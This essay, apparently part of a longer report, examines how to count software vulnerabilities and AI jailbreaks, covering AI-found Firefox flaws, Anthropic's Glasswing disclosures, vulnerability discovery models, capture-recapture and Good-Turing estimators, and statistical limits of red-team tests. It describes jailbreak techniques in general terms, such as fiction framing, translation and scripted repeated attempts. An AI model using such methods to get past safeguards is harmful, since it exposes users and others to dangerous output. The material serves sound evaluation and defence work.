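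The browser Firefox allows a closer comparison, because it stayed nearly the same while the models searching it for vulnerabilities improved. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this first trial.

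The two searches may have differed in length and method as well as in the model, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure how much better Mythos is. But Firefox can hardly have become twelve times worse between versions 148 and 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports Mozilla's statement that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Fixing these existing flaws made Firefox safer, even though its record now looked worse.

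Most of these 271 flaws probably never got their own CVE. Linuxiac's ranking by product lists only 255 Firefox CVEs for the first half of 2026, fewer than the flaws Mythos found for one release, so some of the fixes must have shared an entry or had none. The kernel team, by contrast, gives each fix its own CVE number.

Across all software, the number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, estimated that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them. For the first half of the year, VulnCheck found in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general.

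The low share shows that a count of CVEs is a poor guide to the number of attacks, but it doesn't show that the surge was harmless. If better searching had only added flaws that attackers ignore, the exploited share should have fallen. In 2025, attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. A share of 1.4% of 100,000 would be about 1,400, so the number of exploited flaws has more than tripled if VulnCheck counted the same way in both years. Attackers may be using better tools too, or VulnCheck may have become better at detecting attacks.

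The share is also hard to interpret because the numbers of exploited and published flaws can change for unrelated reasons. Zero Day Clock (2026), a public scoreboard, deliberately does not divide one by the other. It notes that the number of published flaws grew partly because the CVE programme let more organisations issue identifiers, which did not similarly expand lists of exploited flaws. Those lists also differ from one another. By mid-October 2026, the US government's list had added 26 Microsoft flaws that year, while Microsoft had fixed over 4,000. That is about 0.65%, less than half of VulnCheck's figure for all software.

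### Found, reported and fixed

Finding a flaw makes software safer only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives outside organisations access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source projects itself, and its public records show how much the number of findings can differ from the number of fixes. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and are as of 2 November. The two that involve VulnCheck come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

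| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | Possible flaws found |
| 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms had reviewed |
| 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as valid |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to the people who maintain the software |
| 733 | Public advisories assigned, including CVEs |
| 629 | Findings for which a patch had appeared after the report |
| 442 | CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic by 9 November |
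| 217 | Findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, by VulnCheck's count |

VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, gets a rate of 0.6%, and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, objects that VulnCheck used the lower of two figures for fixes. Dividing the 629 patches by the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received gives a rate of 12%. That seems a fairer measure of how maintainers responded, since they couldn't act on reports they hadn't received. Even at that rate, thousands of reported flaws have no patch, though some may turn out not to be real. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck ends its post by advertising its own products.

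Anthropic's headline accuracy rate of 94.2% also has a limited basis. It covers only the findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total, and counts duplicates as valid. Anthropic also sent thousands of unreviewed reports to projects that had asked for them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Six others were real but minor. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

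Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 two months later. VulnCheck says this is because other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) likewise says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. As independent finders report more of the same flaws, adding up their reports will increasingly overstate the number of distinct flaws.

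### When a count does carry a signal

Vulnerability counts can still be useful. Christey and Martin themselves wrote that meaningful statistics are possible, though very difficult to produce. One of the best examples is *Milk or Wine* (2006), in which Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied fifteen versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years to see whether it became more secure with age.

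A simple count of reports per year would have mixed old flaws with flaws in newly added code, so Ozment and Schechter used the project's version history to work out when each vulnerability entered the code. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the first version they studied. Tracking only these, they found strong statistical evidence that reports of them became less frequent over time. The decline was slow, since these flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

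This trend is far more informative than a ranking of products because Ozment and Schechter compared one body of code with itself and used one definition of a vulnerability throughout. But they could not hold search effort constant. If researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD, or had already found everything their tools could find, reports would have declined even if many flaws remained. A new tool could then have reversed the trend, as AI did for the kernel in 2026.

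In his dissertation, Ozment later proposed using an auction to measure directly how hard it is to find a new vulnerability in a system. If nobody will supply a vulnerability for less than $100,000, the system is probably harder to break than a system where someone will supply one for $500. Timm and colleagues estimated the same kind of measure for four AI models, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

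### Where the comparison with jailbreaks breaks down

All four biases have counterparts in AI. Researchers choose which models to attack, non-disclosure agreements keep some results private, publishers merge or split techniques as they like, and developers grade severity by their own standards. The kernel's count rose more than tenfold after a change in the rules, so a new bounty programme could plausibly raise a model's jailbreak count in a similar way. But software vulnerabilities are easier to count than jailbreaks.

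A software flaw usually has a location in the code. Two people who disagree about whether they have found the same kernel flaw can check whether the same code change fixes what each of them found. A jailbreak can seldom be traced to a line of code in a language model. If one jailbreak disguises a request as fiction, another translates it into Welsh, and a third does both, someone could count one flaw, two or three, and could not use a patch to check which count is right.

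Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A tester who makes only a few attempts can therefore miss a jailbreak that works. Some software flaws also appear only intermittently, especially those that depend on timing, but someone can still inspect the faulty code. Anyone counting jailbreaks has to decide how often a prompt must succeed, and over how many attempts, before it counts as one.

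Fixes are less definite as well. When the kernel's developers correct a faulty line, every attack that relied on that fault stops working. A model's developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but this may only make the jailbreak less likely to work. If the success rate drops from 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,500, the developer might reasonably call the problem fixed, yet an attacker with an automated script would still succeed after about 1,500 attempts on average. A slightly different prompt might also succeed more often. It is therefore risky to assume that a model with 271 reported and "fixed" jailbreaks has 271 fewer weaknesses, although the same assumption is roughly safe for Firefox.

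Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calls the browser's defects "finite" and thinks defenders can find them all. Mozilla's optimism rests on the fact that a program has a limited amount of code that can contain flaws, and each good fix leaves one fewer. But people can phrase a harmful request to an AI model in practically endless ways, and it is unclear how many distinct weaknesses account for the phrasings that work.

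## Models of how discoveries accumulate

If Firefox's defects are finite, as Holley thinks, people should find new ones more and more slowly, and the running total should level off near the true number. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to predict the final totals by fitting a curve to the number of vulnerabilities reported so far and extending it. The curve's formula is called a vulnerability discovery model. If one of these models worked for jailbreaks, researchers could use it to estimate the total number of flaws in an AI model from the number already known.

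### Four formulas

In the formulas below, Ω(t) is the number of vulnerabilities found by time t. The other letters, except e and ln, are numbers that researchers adjust until the curve matches past data.

| Name | Formula | Assumption | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ω(t) = At + B | Finders keep finding flaws at the same rate | Straight line with no ceiling |
| Anderson thermodynamic | Ω(t) = (k/γ) ln(t) + C | The rate of discovery falls in proportion to 1/t | Steep at first, then ever flatter, but with no ceiling |
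| Rescorla exponential | Ω(t) = N(1 − e^(−λt)) | There are N flaws, all equally easy to find | Steepest at the start, levels off at N |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1) | Attention grows at first, and later the flaws run out | S-shaped, levels off at B |

Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts from a program with many bugs, some much harder to hit than others. Random testing removes the easy ones early and leaves the hard ones. Under certain assumptions, the chance that the next test reveals a bug is about K/t after t tests, where K depends on the original quality of the code, so ten times as much testing makes that chance ten times smaller. Adding up K/t over all the tests gives the logarithm in the table, and γ allows for users being less effective testers than the company's own staff.

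In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla borrowed the exponential formula from reliability engineering, where it described ordinary bugs. In this model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of flaws left, so once people have found half the flaws, they find new ones half as fast as at the start.

The logistic formula also allows for changes in attention. In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, Alhazmi and Malaiya argue that few people search a new operating system for flaws, that more do so as it gains users, and that they lose interest when a successor appears. They set the rate of discovery to A × Ω × (B − Ω), where A is a constant, Ω is the number of flaws found so far, and B is the total number. Ω stands in for rising attention, and B − Ω is the number of flaws left to find. Discovery is fastest when people have found half of the flaws.

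Only the exponential and logistic formulas give a total. With the other two, the count keeps rising for as long as people search.

### Tests on browsers

For years, only the people who proposed these formulas tested them. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) independently tested eight formulas, including the four above, on 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. For each release, Nguyen and Massacci built a monthly running total of vulnerabilities and refitted every formula each month from the sixth month on, which produced 32,504 curves.

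They judged each curve with a chi-square test, which gives the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the curve is right. They counted a probability of 0.80 or more as a good fit, one below 0.05 as a failure, and anything in between as inconclusive. A good fit scored one point, an inconclusive result half a point, and a failure zero. They rejected any formula that averaged less than 0.5 points per curve. In one set of 3,895 fits, the logistic formula had 1,526 good fits and 1,463 inconclusive results, so it averaged 0.58. If inconclusive results had scored zero, it would have averaged 0.39.

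Nguyen and Massacci tested each formula's predictions by fitting a curve to the data up to a certain month and comparing it with the data from later months. The linear formula did best in a release's first year, and the logistic formula did best from month 13 to month 36. No formula fitted well after that, and none could predict 24 months ahead. Anderson's formula fitted badly at every release age.

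Even a good fit is weak evidence for a formula's assumptions. Each month's running total includes all the earlier months, so neighbouring points cannot lie far apart, and a smooth curve can follow them closely even if its assumptions are wrong. The straight line's success also means that a young product's record usually shows no sign of levelling off, which makes the total number of flaws hard to estimate. This matters for AI models because people mostly compare them in the first months after release.

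Whether a formula seemed to work could also depend on what counted as a vulnerability. For one memory flaw in Firefox 13, Mozilla published a single advisory, while its bug tracker and the US National Vulnerability Database had three entries each. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2012), an earlier test of six formulas on 17 browser releases, compared five definitions. When only database entries confirmed by a vendor's advisory were counted, half of the chi-square probabilities for Firefox were above 0.4. Under the other definitions, half were below 0.2.

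None of the six formulas fit the data for Firefox 1.0. People found flaws in it at a steady rate for about 20 months and then found almost none for another 20. Anyone who fitted a curve at that point would have concluded that few flaws were left, but the count then began to rise again. Nguyen and Massacci suspect that people had lost interest in the old release, and that the later finds came from code it shared with newer versions. The count probably levelled off mainly because few people were searching.

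The number of reported flaws is easier to forecast than the number still undiscovered. Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, report that they could predict the number of CVEs published over the next year to within 3% on average. One of their methods uses the backlog of identifiers that organisations have reserved but not yet published. These forecasts help a company plan for the number of patches to expect, but they don't require an estimate of undiscovered flaws.

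### Hours of searching instead of months

In Anderson's formula, t is the number of tests, but the browser studies used months instead. That substitution works only if people do the same amount of testing every month. If testing grows exponentially, the logarithm of the number of tests rises in a straight line over time, so Anderson's formula predicts the same straight line that fitted young browsers best. The browser data are therefore evidence against using his formula with months, but not against his reasoning about tests.

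Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, argues more broadly that calendar time is a poor measure of the effort spent finding flaws. If two people search full time for a week before they find a flaw, the flaw took two weeks of work, though only one week passed. The searchers' skill and whether they work full time also matter. Ozment knew of no vulnerability database that recorded this effort, and he doubted that any would, because many finders work outside the company that makes the software.

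Alhazmi and Malaiya tried to get around the problem by using the number of users as a substitute for effort. Malaiya's lecture slides, *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, show the exponential formula fitted to Windows 98 with "user-months" (one person using the system for one month) on the horizontal axis. The fit was almost perfect and implied a total of 37 vulnerabilities, but the same slides list 84 known ones. Malaiya notes that flaws in code shared with Windows XP may have turned up in the newer system, where this curve would not account for them. Ozment objects that the share of users who look for vulnerabilities can differ between products and change over time, for instance when a product is in the news.

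To see how months can mislead, put hours of searching into the exponential formula:

finds = N(1 − exp(−k × hours))

Here k is the chance per hour of finding any given flaw. Suppose an AI model has 1,000 flaws and k is 0.0001. Researchers search for 100 hours in the first month, 400 in the second, after the model makes headlines, and 100 in the third. They can expect to find about 10 flaws in the first month, 39 in the second and 9 in the third. That is between 9 and 10 flaws per 100 hours in every month, and more than 940 flaws remain at the end. But a monthly chart would show a sharp rise and fall, which readers could mistake for the model becoming much worse and then recovering, perhaps because its flaws were running out.

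Hours are a fair measure only if the searchers and their tools stay the same. A better tool raises k, and an hour searching Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview probably turned up far more than an hour with Claude Opus 4.6. Finds can also come in clusters, although these formulas treat each one as independent. If a programmer has made the same mistake in ten places, finding the first leads quickly to the other nine. Ozment suggests counting such a cluster as a single detection. For jailbreaks, a successful technique and its many variants would then add one point to the curve.

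### Why early counts cannot reveal the total

Even with a perfect record of effort, a short search cannot tell a few easy flaws from many hard ones. Suppose model A has 100 flaws and k is 0.001, while model B has 1,000 flaws and k is 0.0001. The formula gives these expected finds:

| Hours of searching | Model A (100 flaws) | Model B (1,000 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 39 | 49 |
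| 1,000 | 63 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 95 | 259 |

After 100 hours, the expected counts differ by less than half a flaw, while chance alone typically moves each count by about three. The expected counts are so close because the formula is almost the same as N × k × hours when k × hours is small. At that stage, we can estimate only the product N × k from the data, and it is 0.1 finds per hour for both models. The two models become easy to tell apart at around 1,000 hours, by which time the searchers have found nearly two-thirds of A's flaws.

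Real data can also fit two formulas that imply very different totals. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted their formulas to Windows XP when people had found 88 vulnerabilities in it. The exponential and logistic formulas both passed the chi-square test, with probabilities of 0.955 and 0.918, but the exponential formula implied a total of 5,629 vulnerabilities and the logistic one implied 107.5. Malaiya's slides later reported 728 known vulnerabilities, nearly seven times the logistic total.

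The exponential model's estimate of total vulnerabilities was also about 5,630 for Windows 95 and for Red Hat Linux 6.2, which are very different systems. The three systems are unlikely to have had the same number. More probably, the data hardly constrained the total, N, and the fitting software left it near its starting value while adjusting λ to match the slope.

Even a clear plateau would not show that most flaws had been found, because some flaws may be far harder to find than others. Suppose model A also has 100,000 flaws that each have a one in 100 million chance of being found per hour. After 3,000 hours, the expected count would be 98 instead of 95. The curve would appear to level off near 100 even though almost all of the flaws remained undiscovered.

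Hidden flaws can matter because an attacker needs only one. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searched for a million hours would find and fix about 1,000 bugs, but the system would be barely harder to break, because the chance that the attacker's bug was among them would be only about one in 1,000.

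### Could the number of flaws be unlimited?

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that software will always have more vulnerabilities to find. He starts from the halting problem: Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Spring then imagines a procedure that labels each state of any program as secure or vulnerable. A state is roughly everything in the computer's memory at one moment. The procedure would need to know whether the list of states ever ends. The list ends only if the program stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

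Turing's proof concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Spring replies that a program connected to a network can receive unlimited input, and that even an isolated program has too many states to check. With 3.5 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers consider a search hopeless when the number of possibilities has 78 digits. Proofs about a program's behaviour can cover huge groups of states at once, but Spring estimates that even after a very successful effort, the number of states left to check would have over a million digits.

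This is a good argument against promising to find every vulnerability in every program, but it does not show that any particular program has an unlimited number of them. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove that a specific program is free of certain kinds of flaw, as Spring accepts. The number of states is also a poor guide to the number of flaws, because one missing check can create more vulnerable states than anyone could list, and correcting one line can remove them all. Spring agrees that equivalent states should count as one vulnerability, so we can't infer the number of vulnerabilities from a state count with billions of digits.

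Evidence from real software doesn't settle whether the supply of vulnerabilities is limited. Rescorla could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for long periods, as we would expect if the supply were practically endless. In OpenBSD, reports of old flaws became less frequent, but Ozment notes in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that later work with more data found that the decline began later and was slower than he had first estimated. Even a clear decline could occur with an unlimited supply of flaws that are increasingly hard to find. In Anderson's formula, the rate of discovery keeps falling while the total count grows without limit.

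Spring's practical advice holds despite these objections, because someone with a limited budget needs much the same precautions whether a system has a million flaws or infinitely many. He recommends assuming that another vulnerability exists, patching quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in.

A failed search is more informative than he suggests, however. He imagines someone feeding generated inputs to a program for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability, and says it is unclear what to conclude about how many remain. The number is unclear, but we can put a rough upper limit on the rate at which this method finds flaws. If it found one per 100 hours on average, and finds were independent, 300 hours without one would happen only about 5% of the time. The next flaw will therefore probably take this method more than 100 hours to find, however many flaws there are.

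### What to measure for jailbreaks

The number of remaining jailbreaks is defined only if someone fixes the set of prompts, the success threshold and the rule for merging similar prompts. If the 1,000 random attacks that Timm and colleagues ran were a fair sample of their toolkit's 100 million variants, the toolkit contains more than 6 million universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and about 2 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding one more optional component to the toolkit could double the number of variants, and perhaps both totals, without any change to either model.

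Many jailbreaks could exist even if a test finds none. If one variant in 1,000 worked against Claude Fable 5, a random test of 1,000 variants would miss all the working ones 37% of the time, even though the toolkit would contain about 100,000 universal jailbreaks for that model.

The number of distinct weaknesses behind these prompts may be much smaller. Statistical methods such as capture-recapture use how often searchers find the same flaws to estimate how many remain undiscovered, but they also require a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same.

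A more useful quantity is the effort needed to find the next flaw. Ozment names the total and the "mean time to next vulnerability" as the two most useful estimates these formulas can provide. For AI models, hours of searching, attempts or money are better measures of this effort than calendar time. In the earlier example, the next flaw initially takes about 10 hours to find in either model. After 3,000 hours of searching, it takes about 200 hours in model A and 13 or 14 in model B. Researchers can estimate this effort from their most recent finds without knowing the total. It is also relevant to the question Spring leaves open, whether defenders can make the next vulnerability cost attackers more than it is worth.

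The estimated effort still depends on who is searching and how. In the random tests by Timm and colleagues, finding a universal jailbreak took about 16 attempts for Grok and 56 for Gemini, a ratio of 3.5. With attacks composed by experts, it took 1.3 attempts for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini, a ratio of 1.7. Gemini appears harder to break in both searches, but by different amounts. Estimates of effort therefore need to be reported with the search method used, and a new method can quickly make them obsolete.

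The number of attempts matters in the same way when an attacker wants an answer to one particular harmful request. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* gives a 50% success rate over ten attempts, but the results could be very different for an attacker who tries more times. The table shows the share of requests that would eventually succeed under three invented assumptions, all of which treat attempts as independent.

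| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% for every request | 7% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Varies widely between requests | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, the share of requests that still fail after n attempts is 10/(10 + n). For large n, this share falls in proportion to 1/n, much as the failure rate does in Anderson's formula. In both cases, this happens because the easy cases succeed early, leaving the hard ones.

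All three defences would get the same score in a test with ten attempts. If an attacker used a script to try each request 1,000 times, the last defence would still hold for half of the requests, and the first for almost none. Reporting success rates at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would reveal this difference. But real attempts are seldom independent. A skilled attacker learns from failures, so the success rate rises faster with more attempts. The developer of a closed model may also block an account after a few suspicious requests, which can end the attempts early.

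## Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Searchers often find the same flaw more than once, but a discovery curve uses only the running total of flaws and ignores these repeats. If nearly every new report describes a known flaw, there are probably few easy-to-find flaws left. Capture-recapture and Good-Turing estimators, which ecologists also use to count animals and species, use repeats to estimate what remains unfound. A third estimator puts an upper bound on the failure rate when a test has found no failures.

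### Capture-recapture

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in a model and team B finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. B has found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If B was equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, then B's 30 finds are 30% of all the flaws, and the model has 100:

estimated total = A's finds × B's finds / finds in common = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 distinct flaws, so an estimated 42 remain. That estimate is rough even in ideal conditions. If the model really has 100 flaws, chance alone will put the overlap between 8 and 16 about 95% of the time. An overlap of 8 would give an estimated total of 150 flaws, and an overlap of 16 would give 75.

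The formula assumes that the teams search independently. If both start from the same public list of techniques, they might have 24 finds in common instead of 12. The estimate then falls to 50, and since they have found 46 distinct flaws, only 4 seem to remain, even though the model has not changed. Searchers who use similar AI tools can cause the same error without ever seeing each other's work. The surge of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws may therefore mean only that many people were searching with similar models, not that flaws were running out.

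Even when teams work independently, the estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. For example, a model might have 20 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 980 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. Each team would find about 38 flaws, and about 17 of them would be the same. The estimate would be 85, although the model has 1,000. The estimate can also be too high if the teams search in different ways. If team A only translates requests into rare languages and team B only uses role-play, they might share 3 finds, and the estimate would be 400.

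The model must also stay the same between the two searches. If the developer fixes 20 of the 40 flaws A found before B starts, 80 remain. B finds 30% of those, or 24, including 6 that A also found. The estimate is then 40 × 24 / 6 = 160, twice the 80 that remain.

For jailbreaks, the estimate also depends on the rule for merging similar prompts. If two prompts match only when their wording is identical, the teams' findings will barely overlap and the estimate will be very large. If all role-play prompts count as one flaw, nearly all the findings will match and the estimate will barely exceed the number of flaws the teams have already found.

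### Good-Turing

The number of remaining flaws may be the wrong target anyway. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They instead estimate the chance that the next user will meet a defect nobody has recorded. Their formula goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts:

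chance that the next encounter is new ≈ flaws seen exactly once / all recorded encounters

Suppose a developer has recorded 200 encounters with flaws, and 30 of them involve a flaw that appears only once in the record. The chance that the next encounter involves a new flaw is about 30/200, or 0.15. To see why, imagine that one of the 200 encounters, picked at random, had happened last. Its flaw would have been new only if it appeared in none of the other 199, which is true for 30 of the 200.

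If all 200 encounters were failures, 0.15 is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The chance that the next conversation will include a new kind of failure is much lower, because most conversations involve no failure. If the 200 failures came from 100,000 conversations, that chance is 30/100,000, or 0.03%.

On average, the estimate slightly overstates users' risk, because the formula treats every flaw seen once as a sign of others not yet seen, although some are common flaws that happened to turn up once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the estimate as an upper bound, but it can fall below the true risk in individual samples. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs, it was at least as high as the true risk in 53% of samples of 25 encounters and 57% of samples of 50.

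A developer who wants a reliable limit therefore has to add a margin for error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the estimate is off by at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n), where n is the number of encounters. For 200 encounters and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.36, so the true chance could be from zero to 0.51. With 20,000 encounters, the margin shrinks to 0.036. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

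More data will not always help with very rare failures. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no formula can reliably estimate the chance of encountering an undiscovered flaw, in relative terms, for every possible pattern of flaw frequencies. If the true chance is one in a million and the estimate is one in 10,000, the difference is tiny in absolute terms, but the estimate is a hundred times too high. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to tolerate needs an estimate that is accurate in relative terms.

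This formula doesn't work on most public data because it needs a record of every encounter with a flaw, including repeats. Public lists usually have one entry per flaw, so for a list of 58 jailbreaks the formula gives 58/58, which implies that every future encounter will reveal a new one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that people file most defects only once, however many users run into them, and that an archive covering many releases mixes different products, so they tested their method only on simulated data. They recommend using automatic records such as crash reports. An AI developer could use conversation logs in the same way, but would first have to detect the harmful answers, because they don't cause crashes.

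Automated testing does produce a complete record. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to see what breaks. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran one for a week on a widely used image library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to less than one in a million. No input had crashed the program, and since a first crash would count as a new discovery, the estimated chance that the next input would cause one was no higher than these figures.

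Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, using a formula in which the number still unseen is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths taken once and f₂ the number taken twice. His figures imply a total of about 6,370 after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had already found 5,392, so the estimates were fairly close, but the 24-hour estimate was too low.

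Estimation is difficult partly because a fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements within another five minutes. It covered 83.3%, because it had found a way into a new part of the code. Jailbreakers also learn from earlier attempts, and one new idea can make a long run of failed attempts irrelevant.

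The same formula also estimates different things depending on who produces the encounters. Böhme's results hold only for inputs that his fuzzer could generate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas want the encounters to come from users, so that a flaw's frequency reflects how many people it affects. A record of bounty researchers' encounters would instead indicate what they are likely to find next, which could differ greatly from the risk to an ordinary user.

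### When a test finds nothing

If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a test of 1,000 attempts finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%. A chatbot that has a million similar conversations a day could still fail in up to 3,000 of them.

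If the 1,000 random attacks that Timm and colleagues ran against Claude Fable 5 were a fair sample of their toolkit, then by the same limit the toolkit could contain up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks that the test missed.

Tests often sample far too few replies per prompt to reveal much. Five clean replies to one prompt rule out only failure rates above 45%. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts to a Qwen model five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the first run, 790 failed at least once in the second. With more replies per prompt, the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554, while the share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Some of the extra failures may be errors by the automated judge, which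 agreed with a human on 80% of the 200 responses they both scored.

The bound also requires attempts to be independent, but test prompts often come in families with similar wording. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Repeated replies to the same prompt can also be correlated. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats them as independent but warns that its error bars may be too narrow as a result.

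Published results often omit the data needed for the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which says that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts that produced one.

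### How far one result should move belief

An upper limit shows which failure rates a clean test makes implausible. Kaur also asks how much the test should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, that a model fails at some rate p or at half that rate, and calculates how many times likelier the result is under one than the other. She defines the test's evidential ceiling as the largest shift in belief that a single result can produce within a given testing budget.

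For a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark called AdvBench, her formulas give these results for someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely:

| Rates compared | Belief in the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.133% or 0.067% | 41% | 59% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |

At a rate of 1%, a clean test reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, and one failure changes them by a factor of about 7. Kaur measures evidence on a logarithmic scale, so the clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure. At 0.1%, the factors are only 1.3 and 1.5, and the failure provides 1.7 times as much evidence as the clean test. The two results provide equal evidence at a rate of about 1.33 in 1,000. For a test of size n, this rate is about 0.69/n, so it falls as the test gets longer.

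Kaur uses the 1% case to argue against people who dismiss clean benchmarks as worthless. In that case, even one failure is evidence for the safer hypothesis. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. One failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. Whatever the rate, though, a failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no clean test can rule out.

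The rarer a failure is, the more prompts a clean test, one that finds no failures, needs to provide useful evidence about its rate. Reducing the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 clean prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. If a test is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures.

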